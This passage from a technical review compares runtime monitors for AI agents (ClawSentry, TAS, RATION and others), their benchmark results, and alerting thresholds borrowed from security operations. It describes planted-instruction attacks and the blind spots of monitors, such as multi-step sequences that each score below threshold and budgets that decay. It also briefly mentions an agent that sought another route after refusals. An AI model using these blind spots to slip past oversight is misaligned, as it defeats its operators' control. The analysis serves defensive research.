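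Blocking also doesn't fully restore the performance the agent would have had without the skill. The protected agent completed 15 tasks, while the agent with no skill completed 26. Wang and colleagues explain that by the time the gateway refuses an action, the agent has already read the package and planned around it. Restarting the task in a fresh session without the skill might recover some of the 11 missing tasks, but they did not test this.

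### What the component tests isolate

Wang and colleagues also switched off two parts of the system, one at a time, on a sample of 60 cases. Attack success rose from 12.7% to 23.7% without the package review and to 19.3% without the memory of denied actions. These increases correspond to seven and four extra successful attacks.

Neither test isolates the composite score. The paper doesn't report results without the score, with different weights or thresholds, or with a sum in place of the maximum. It also doesn't test the injection multiplier or either model stage separately. The reasoning behind the formula is sound, but the tests don't show how much the formula contributes to the protection. An operator could begin to measure this by replaying logged calls with different settings and counting how many change level.

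The choice of reviewer made only a modest difference, with attack success ranging from 11.1% to 17.2% across five models. The judges behind the Skill Agentic Risk Score disagreed far more. ClawSentry's fixed rules may explain its steadier results, since they limit what a reviewer can change, but this test changed both model stages and the package review together.

Another experiment compared three responses to a package that the review had flagged, using Claude Code with the model MiniMax-M3.

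| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the package | 5 of 59 | 8.5% | 18.6% |
| Send the agent a safety note during the task | 6 of 57 | 10.5% | 17.5% |
| Add a warning to the package's documentation | 14 of 57 | 24.6% | 21.1% |

The written warning is clearly the weakest response. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent may already have read the package, and that a general warning gives it little reason to distrust a skill the user asked for.

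The ClawSentry paper also concludes that blocking is better than the note, because the note has to counteract a package that has already influenced the agent. That may be true, but the evidence is only one attack and one task. A stronger practical argument for blocking is that some agent programs can't show the agent a note while it works.

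## TAS: risk that builds up over several steps

ClawSentry adds up to 0.50 to a call's score for recent activity in the session, and Proxilion looks for the usual sequence of steps in a break-in. But most of the monitors described so far judge each call largely by itself, so they can pass a harmful sequence whose steps all look mild. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

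*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the same problem for conversations. It occurs when a session is harmful as a whole and every turn scores below the single-turn threshold, but a score that includes the history crosses its own threshold.

### Four restarts scored 40

Suppose each of four restarts scores 40 and the alert threshold is 50. A monitor that scores each call separately allows all four without an alert. Using the average or maximum score for the session wouldn't trigger an alert either, because both are 40.

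A running sum adds each new score to the total. A decaying sum first multiplies the old total by a factor, here 0.5, so that older calls count for less. A measure of the worst outcomes is based on the most harmful results each call might have. Suppose 19 restarts in 20 go smoothly and score 37, while one in 20 corrupts data and scores 97. The average is 40, but the worst 5% of outcomes score 97.

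| Restart | Score alone | Running sum | Decaying sum | Worst 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 97 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 97 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 70 | 97 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 75 | 97 |

Both sums trigger an alert at the second restart, but a long series of harmless calls would also trigger one with the running sum. If each call scored 1, the running sum would reach 50 at the 50th call, while the decaying sum would never reach 2. With a steady score s, a decaying sum levels off at s / (1 − factor), which here is twice the score. Calls that score 25 or less could therefore continue forever without triggering an alert with the decaying sum.

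The last measure reacts to the first restart only because one restart in 20 is dangerous by itself. If every restart scored 40, the worst 5% would too, and only the sums would detect the sequence.

### How TAS scores a step

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes TAS, a system that gives an agent's whole workflow a single risk budget. TAS combines a running sum with a measure of the worst outcomes. Tail risk refers to outcomes that are unlikely but cause very large losses. An average hides such outcomes, since a 1% chance of a loss of 50 adds only 0.5 to it.

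TAS first calculates a cost for the step from fixed rules. It searches the tool's name and arguments for telltale words, personal data and outside addresses, and uses them to rate the call low, medium, high or critical. The cost is then

cost = base × operation × destination × personal data + name penalty

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 for low, 2 for medium, 6 for high, 12 for critical |
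| Operation | 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending, 2.2 for irreversible actions |
| Destination | 1.8 if outside the organization, otherwise 1 |
| Personal data | 1 to 2.5, depending on how much the rules detect |
| Name penalty | 0 to 2, for words such as "payment" or "admin" |

A harmless read uses 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the workflow's total budget of 20. If the tool that emails the customer data is called "send_email", its name contains two danger words, which makes the call critical, and the outside address brings the amount to at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 38.9. Even an email to a colleague would use at least 21.6, so under these rules alone the agent could never send one.

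A language model, GPT-5 mini, also scores the step from 0 to 1, which may soften the result. Its instructions define scores up to 0.3 as low risk, 0.3 to 0.6 as medium, 0.6 to 0.85 as high and anything above that as critical. Unlike Proxilion's thresholds, these bands don't trigger a response, because the budget triggers it. Pan and colleagues don't give the formula they use to combine the model's score with the rule-based cost, so an operator can't calculate how a change from 0.59 to 0.61 would affect the result.

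The model's instructions also have an optional field for the goal of the attack, which a monitor in real use wouldn't know. The paper doesn't specify whether this field was filled in during the tests. If it was, the results are too favorable.

To test how much scoring errors matter, Pan and colleagues altered 10% of the scores at random. Attack success barely changed, rising from 45.2% to 45.6%, but the share of tasks completed in runs without an attack fell from 63.6% to 59.4%.

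### The tail estimate and the budget

Before allowing a step, TAS generates 200 possible outputs for it, calculates the cost of each and ranks the costs from lowest to highest. The tail estimate M uses only the top of the ranking:

M = Σ wₖcₖ, for k from 190 to 200

Here cₖ is the cost ranked k-th, and the weights wₖ add up to 1 and increase with rank. The highest weight is only about 5% larger than the lowest, so M is close to a plain average of the 11 highest costs. TAS compares it with the remaining budget, which is 20 minus the cost of all the steps so far:

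- If M is below the remaining budget, TAS allows the step.
- If M equals it, TAS allows the step and then ends the workflow.
- If M is above it, TAS rejects the step, returns the agent to its earlier state and has it choose another action. If the retries (three, for example) all fail, TAS gives a standard safe reply and ends the workflow.

Suppose an agent has made ten harmless reads at 0.4 each and three ordinary writes at 2.6 each. It has used 11.8 and has 8.2 left. For its next call, 189 of the 200 sampled outputs have a risk of 2 and the other 11 have a risk of 9. The average is about 2.4, well below 8.2, but TAS rejects the call because M is 9. TAS would have allowed the same call at the start of the workflow, and if the actual output had a risk of 2, it would have deducted only 2.

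If the rules treat a restart as an ordinary write, the budget is loose enough that TAS allows seven restarts and rejects the eighth. The sampling also raises computation to 2.34 times that of an undefended agent.

The evidence for the separate parts of TAS is weaker than it looks. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark of attacks on agents, instructions planted in outside content succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.65% of cases with full TAS. Replacing the tail estimate with an average raised this to 72.50%. Removing only the increasing weights raised it to 59.75%, which is hard to explain when those weights differ by 5%. Without the budget, TAS has no basis for rejecting anything, so it should perform about as well as no defense, but attacks succeeded in 73.75% of cases, compared with 62.00% for an agent with no defense. Something besides the removed part evidently changed between these runs.

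*RATION* tests accumulation more cleanly because it keeps simple counts. It enforces totals that the user sets, such as at most three emails. It also limits the number of tool calls, the number of calls that write or execute something, and the amount of text the model processes. Du and colleagues learned these limits from earlier harmless runs of similar tasks, setting each at the 95th percentile. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, adding the user's totals to checks on single calls cut attack success from 22.4% to 9.1%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks under attack. Adding the learned limits to the other controls cut attack success from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. On a set of telecom tasks, the learned limits didn't reduce attack success. Totals from the user's own request therefore look like the better place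 to start.

### Seven methods on AgentDojo

Pan and colleagues also compare TAS with other defenses on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while doing tasks such as banking and travel booking. The agents run on GPT-4o. The last column comes from a separate table in the TAS paper.

| Method | Reported false-positive rate | Reported missed attacks | Tasks completed |
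|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 43.26% | 47.51% | 56.74% |
| Progent | 37.28% | 46.51% | 62.72% |
| DRIFT | 69.40% | 15.81% | 30.60% |
| Firewalls | 47.21% | 12.74% | 52.79% |
| Sentinel | 89.81% | 4.96% | 10.19% |
| GuardAgent | 65.07% | 5.04% | 34.93% |
| TAS | 36.68% | 3.93% | 63.32% |

The paper defines the false-positive rate in the usual way but reports a rate of 43.26% for an agent with no defense, which flags nothing. In every row, the rate is exactly 100% minus the share of completed tasks, so it counts all unfinished tasks, whatever the reason. The missed-attack column is the attack success rate, which, as in the ShieldMCP test, doesn't measure detection.

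TAS completed more tasks than the undefended agent, so the 36.68% doesn't mean that it blocked over a third of harmless work. The amount it did block is unknown. *AgentSentry* (2026), which describes another defense tested on AgentDojo, counts the harmless tasks in which that defense wrongly intervenes. An operator would need the same count for TAS.

A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 36.68% would be unusable for most purposes because it would interrupt about 367 of every 1,000 harmless tasks. If one task in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 380 false alarms for each real alarm. Users would soon approve everything without reading it, a habit that Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

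The paper reports that in ASB runs without attacks, GPT-4o completed 80.0% of harmless tasks with no defense and 79.5% with TAS. For AgentDojo, it doesn't specify whether the completed tasks come from runs with or without attacks. The 56.74% in the table lies between the benchmark's own results for undefended GPT-4o, which are 69.0% without attacks and 50.1% with them.

The method listed as Sentinel is AgentSentinel, which is unrelated to Gosmar and Dahl's Sentinel Agents. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed it for agents that operate a whole computer. It suspends sensitive operations on files, processes and the network until fixed rules and a language model have checked them. In its developers' tests, its average defense success rate was 79.6%. Its very low completion rate on AgentDojo may partly reflect a poor fit with that benchmark. When Pan and colleagues used AgentSentinel's test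 procedure with GPT-4o, AgentSentinel had a task-failure rate of 50.0%, compared with 20.5% for TAS.

The Progent result needs even more caution. Progent restricts an agent's tools according to written policies, so its performance depends on who writes them and how. It stopped almost no attacks in the TAS comparison. But when Du and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, it cut attack success from 62.5% to 7.1%, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks with manual policies. The TAS comparison's use of an older model, GPT-4o, is unlikely to explain the difference, since *Progent* (2025) also used that model in its evaluation. The comparison probably used weak policies, and TAS's 43-point lead over Progent would shrink with better ones. DRIFT, which checks calls against a plan and isolates planted instructions, also did much better in Du and colleagues' test than in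 the TAS comparison, with 9.2% attack success and 68.1% of tasks completed under attack.

### What changes with newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist these attacks much better. AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2, the newest model in the TAS paper, in 6.78% of cases without a defense and 1.36% with TAS. The share of tasks completed hardly changed, at 76.91% without TAS and 76.43% with it. TAS lowered the attack success rate by about 5 percentage points, compared with 44 for GPT-4o. In a small test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that two 2026 models resisted all 20 attacks without any defense.

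Defenses are still necessary. On ASB, planted instructions succeeded against undefended GPT-5.2 in 63.15% of cases, and TAS reduced this only to 42.25%. An operator who saw only the AgentDojo result would expect much better protection.

### Long legitimate sessions

A running total never goes down, so a long session can exhaust its budget even if every step is harmless. Counting only the rule-based costs, TAS would end a workflow after 50 harmless reads. An agent making 200 such calls a minute would reach that limit in 15 seconds, while *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes coding sessions that last hours. Pan and colleagues found that a larger budget lets agents complete more tasks but also lets more attacks through. They don't report how many harmless workflows ran out of budget.

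Test data can hide this problem. Mishra and colleagues found that in one collection of conversations, every harmful session had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn. A detector that only counted turns would get a perfect score on it. They therefore built their own benchmark from sessions of equal length.

But length is a useful signal when comparing similar tasks. Du and colleagues compared runs of the same request with and without an attack, and the attacked runs used more tool calls and more text. The objection therefore applies mainly to a single fixed budget for all kinds of work. *RATION* sets separate limits for each kind of task, and when an agent exceeds one, it only holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the limit by half. If the limit were 20 calls, a legitimate session of 200 calls would be interrupted six times but could still finish.

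Resetting the total at a sensible point also helps. For example, resetting it with each new user request would stop earlier work from counting against later work. But if a harmful sequence continues past a reset, the total starts again from zero, so the agent shouldn't be able to trigger a reset itself. Claude Code's auto mode leaves this to the user. It pauses after repeated refusals, and according to the guide *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the count restarts when the user approves an action.

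TAS has no decay within a workflow, but adding it would solve the problem with reads. If the accumulated risk shrank by 5% before each step, the total from harmless reads at 0.4 each would level off at 8, so they could continue indefinitely. The monitor would still reject a run of ordinary writes, but at the tenth write instead of the eighth.

The drawback is that, at that rate of decay, a step loses half its weight within 14 calls, or about four seconds at 200 calls a minute. Decay measured in hours would suit a fast agent better, but an attack spread over several days could still go undetected. Some facts should therefore not decay at all. If an agent has read confidential customer data, a later email to an outside address is just as dangerous after 500 harmless calls as after one. Errico's rule against such emails works this way, however long the session lasts.

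## Risk-based alerting: what thresholds do to human analysts

Security teams were adding up small findings, as TAS does, years before they had AI agents to monitor. A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for signs of attack. Its analysts read the alerts from monitoring tools and decide which to investigate. Crowley (2025) found in the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* that 79% of these centers operate around the clock, and that the most common full team size is only 2 to 10 people.

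### Points for a user or a machine

If every detection produces an alert, three analysts may each see one piece of the same attack and dismiss it. Risk-based alerting, which dates from 2018, collects the pieces first. Splunk, a company that sells software for searching and monitoring logs, describes these steps:

1. A detection finds something mildly suspicious. The software gives it points and stores it without alerting anyone.
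2. Risk factors adjust the points. For example, an operator can multiply them by 1.5 for an administrator.
3. The software adds up the points for each user or machine over a period such as 24 hours.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, such as 100, an analyst receives one alert with all the findings attached.

The points below come from an example in Splunk's guide to the method. Suppose the findings all concern one machine and occur in this order within 24 hours.

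| Finding | Points | Total | Total for an administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on an unusual port | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Possible contact with an attacker's server | 25 | 35 | 52.5 |
| Alert from a noisy intrusion detector | 15 | 50 | 75 |
| New program that starts with the computer | 30 | 80 | 120 |
| New scheduled task | 35 | 115 | 172.5 |

The fifth finding triggers the alert, or the fourth for an administrator. Splunk tells operators that they can raise the threshold to 200 if that suits their environment, but neither total would reach that threshold. Points expire after 24 hours, unlike the costs in TAS's budget. If the first two findings were a day old when the fifth arrived, the total would be only 80.

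A plain sum also gives repeated detections as much weight as different ones, so a harmless program that triggers the 10-point detection eleven times scores 110. Splunk therefore offers other rules that count the distinct kinds of evidence, such as findings from three data sources on one machine within three days.

Splunk, which sells risk-based alerting software, claims that its customers see 50% to 90% fewer alerts, though it warns that alerts may increase at first. Until recently, there was little independent evidence to compare this figure with.

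### A test on eight sets of alerts

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues published *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* in September 2026, and describe it as the first systematic evaluation of risk-based alerting. Instead of setting a threshold, they used the method to score each alert from 0 to 1 and rank the alerts. Analysts work down the list until they run out of time. Ranking let the researchers evaluate every possible threshold at once.

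The researchers tested five scores and their weighted average. AUROC here is the chance that a true alert ranks above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | What raises it | Mean AUROC | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | the detection rule has a high severity level | 0.72 | 12% |
| Accumulation | many alerts from one machine within a minute | 0.81 | 24% |
| Variety | different kinds of alert from one machine within an hour | 0.87 | 44% |
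| Rarity | few alerts of the same kind within a day | 0.48 | 10% |
| Irregularity | alerts of the same kind follow no regular schedule | 0.57 | 10% |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.92** | **100%** |

For each set of alerts, Uetz and colleagues used the average of the weights that worked best on the other seven sets, so the 0.92 comes from data they did not use to choose the weights.

Ranking alerts by rarity worked badly because a rare attack can still cause thousands of identical alerts. In one set, a single kind of attack alert made up 31% of the total, and ranking by rarity put most of the true alerts below the false ones.

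The paper's practical example is a center that can review only the top 10% of its alerts. The example covers the two sets with the smallest share of true alerts.

| | AIT-ADS: network alerts, 4 days | DEDALE: Windows alerts, 27 days |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 9,186 | 1,819 |
| True alerts | 44 | 51 |
| Alerts reviewed | about 919 | about 182 |
| True alerts found, weighted average | 43 | 50 |
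| True alerts found, severity alone | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| False alerts per true one, weighted average | about 20 | about 2.6 |

Analysts would skip 90% of the alerts and miss one true alert in each set. That is a very good result, although on the network data they would still read about 20 false alerts for every true one. The other 43 true alerts would probably still lead an analyst to the attack. But the eight sets come from only five staged attacks, and the paper doesn't report how often analysts would miss a whole attack.

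The ranking also takes time because its best version scores an alert using what happened before and after it. The one-hour window for variety therefore delays the score by 30 minutes. By the same reasoning, the one-day windows for rarity and irregularity would delay it by 12 hours, but an operator could drop those two scores and lose almost nothing.

A version that uses only earlier alerts can rank each new alert immediately, but its mean AUROC is 0.75, barely better than severity alone. On DEDALE, the AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.60. Uetz and colleagues call this drop in performance manageable, but that seems too optimistic.

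The paper answers yes to the question in its title, provided that analysts benefit from reading fewer false alerts. It doesn't test this on any analysts.

Only one of the eight data sets contains real everyday activity. It comes from 44 servers at a business software company, where six detection rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week, and the ranking was almost perfect there. The other seven sets come from test networks with simulated users. Four of these last less than two hours, and in one of the four, 98% of the alerts are true, which no real security operations center would see. These short sets didn't inflate the mean AUROC, which rises to 0.99 without them.

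### How people treat frequent false alarms

Alert fatigue is the tendency to miss real alarms after seeing too many false ones. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) gives the example of the retailer Target, where attackers stole customers' card data in 2013. A new detection tool found the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the main center in Minneapolis, which ignored it.

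In the same researchers' survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. But interviews with 21 practitioners showed that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects something that the organization has a good reason to allow. Organizations can remove such alarms by adding exceptions for the known activity, but not by improving the detector.

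*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) measured the effect of false alarms on performance. Its 51 participants, recruited mainly through university computing programs, each judged 50 alarms about suspicious logins. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The second group took 40% longer, but its detection rate was not significantly different.

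Precision was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second, mostly because the second group had fewer true alarms to find rather than because its judgment was worse. If the first group had judged the second group's alarms with the skill it showed on its own, its precision would have been about 39%. Both groups made the right decision about three-quarters of the time.

The sessions lasted only an hour, so they can't show the effect of months of false alarms. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people did miss more phishing emails, but only when 99% of emails were harmless. If 10 calls in 100,000 are attacks, more than 99% of the alerts from a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate will be false.

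*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, reports that analysts in practice cope with alert fatigue by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too much on the tool's own severity score. With a composite score, analysts with these habits would give the least attention to attacks that score just above the alert threshold.

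People who supervise AI agents can take a more drastic step and approve everything automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reported problems. Some users chose it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 290 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even a careful reader couldn't judge the command.

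### Two hundred reviews a day

Suppose an organization's agents make 100,000 calls a day and its staff can review 200 of them. Staff can then review at most 0.2% of calls, so the alert threshold must be at the 99.8th percentile of scores. If 10 of the calls are attacks, no more than 5% of the reviews can find one, however good the score is. If the agents' workload doubles, the share that staff can review falls to 0.1%, and the threshold has to rise even though no call has become safer.

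*SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert. At that pace, even 200 reviews take 33 to 67 hours, a full shift for four to eight analysts. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, uses a similar calculation to estimate that 4,500 alerts a day would require nearly 94 analysts. It also reports that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

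Most of the false-positive rates measured for agent monitors are too high for this limit. CARE's 0.91% would produce about 910 false alarms a day, and even the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for auto mode would produce 400. Analysts who picked 200 alerts at random from a queue of 1,000 would see only a fifth of the attacks in it, so the order of the queue matters as much as the threshold.

A threshold derived from costs does not account for how many alerts staff can review. With the invented costs used for NEXUS, an alert is worth sending when the probability of an attack is at least 0.17%. Suppose 1,000 calls a day meet that condition, but staff can review only the 200 most suspicious. If the 200th has a 1% probability of being an attack, the real threshold is 1%. The cost formula would give this threshold if reading an alert cost 6 instead of 1. At that cost, the threshold for blocking should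 fall from 5.1% to 3.8%.

On a quiet day, only 50 calls might reach 0.17%. A rule based purely on capacity would still send 200 for review, and 150 of them wouldn't be worth reading. The operator should therefore use costs to decide which calls merit review, and capacity only to limit how many are reviewed.

Fatigue is a reason to stay below the limit. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. Each further review lowers the reviewer's reliability by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. The test used 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents. With a capacity of 50 reviews, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 22% got through when the reviewer saw 72% of the actions.

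Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Anthropic's blind test gives the curve some support, since people blocked fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. But the test also suggests that even fresh reviewers miss most dangerous commands, so the curve is far too optimistic in assuming that they start out catching all of them.

### What a mistake costs in each tier

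A false alert takes up 10 to 20 minutes of an analyst's attention and may leave less for the next alert. The AI agent keeps working in the meantime.

A false block stops the agent's work and can create more work for the person supervising it. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether this approach stayed within the limit the refusals were meant to set.

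A false termination can destroy all the work a session has done. If 200 harmless calls a day each ended a session with two hours of unsaved progress, the organization would lose 400 hours of agents' work, and some sessions would have to start again from scratch. The loss depends heavily on what the operator can recover. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends checkpoints and a way to undo both code changes and other actions. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the organization would lose at most about 33 hours to the same 200 errors, plus the time to restart.

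Too many errors in the upper tiers can also lead operators to switch those tiers off. Target's tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had disabled that feature. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, this is common, because most centers have learned from false alarms not to trust automatic responses that could disrupt the business.

### What carries over to AI agents

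Variety is probably the most useful idea for agent monitors to borrow. A gateway could count how many different analyzers flagged something in a session, which would distinguish a varied attack from one harmless action repeated many times. Uetz and colleagues also suggest showing analysts the individual scores alongside the total, which would work equally well for tool calls.

The pace of risk-based alerting doesn't suit a gateway that checks an AI agent's calls. In its guide, Splunk questions whether a center needs to know about each detection within five minutes, since attackers typically stay in a network for months. An agent making 200 calls a minute makes 1,000 calls in five minutes, and 6,000 in the half hour that the best version of the ranking needs. That version could help analysts find bad sessions afterward, but the gateway has to decide before each call runs, using only what has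 already happened.

It's also unclear what normal behavior looks like for an agent. Accumulation works if ordinary activity rarely causes bursts of alerts, and irregularity works if harmless automation keeps to a schedule. A busy agent might cause frequent bursts and follow no schedule, and none of the eight sets was designed to test this. People also change how they use agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often, so a sudden rise in interruptions could reflect a user's growing experience instead of an attack.

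Even with a good record of past behavior, reviewers may disagree about which actions were acceptable. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the 125 actions as each one. The cautious reviewer rated 45 safe, while the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more closely, but a threshold tuned to one person's labels could still give a colleague far too many or far too few alerts.
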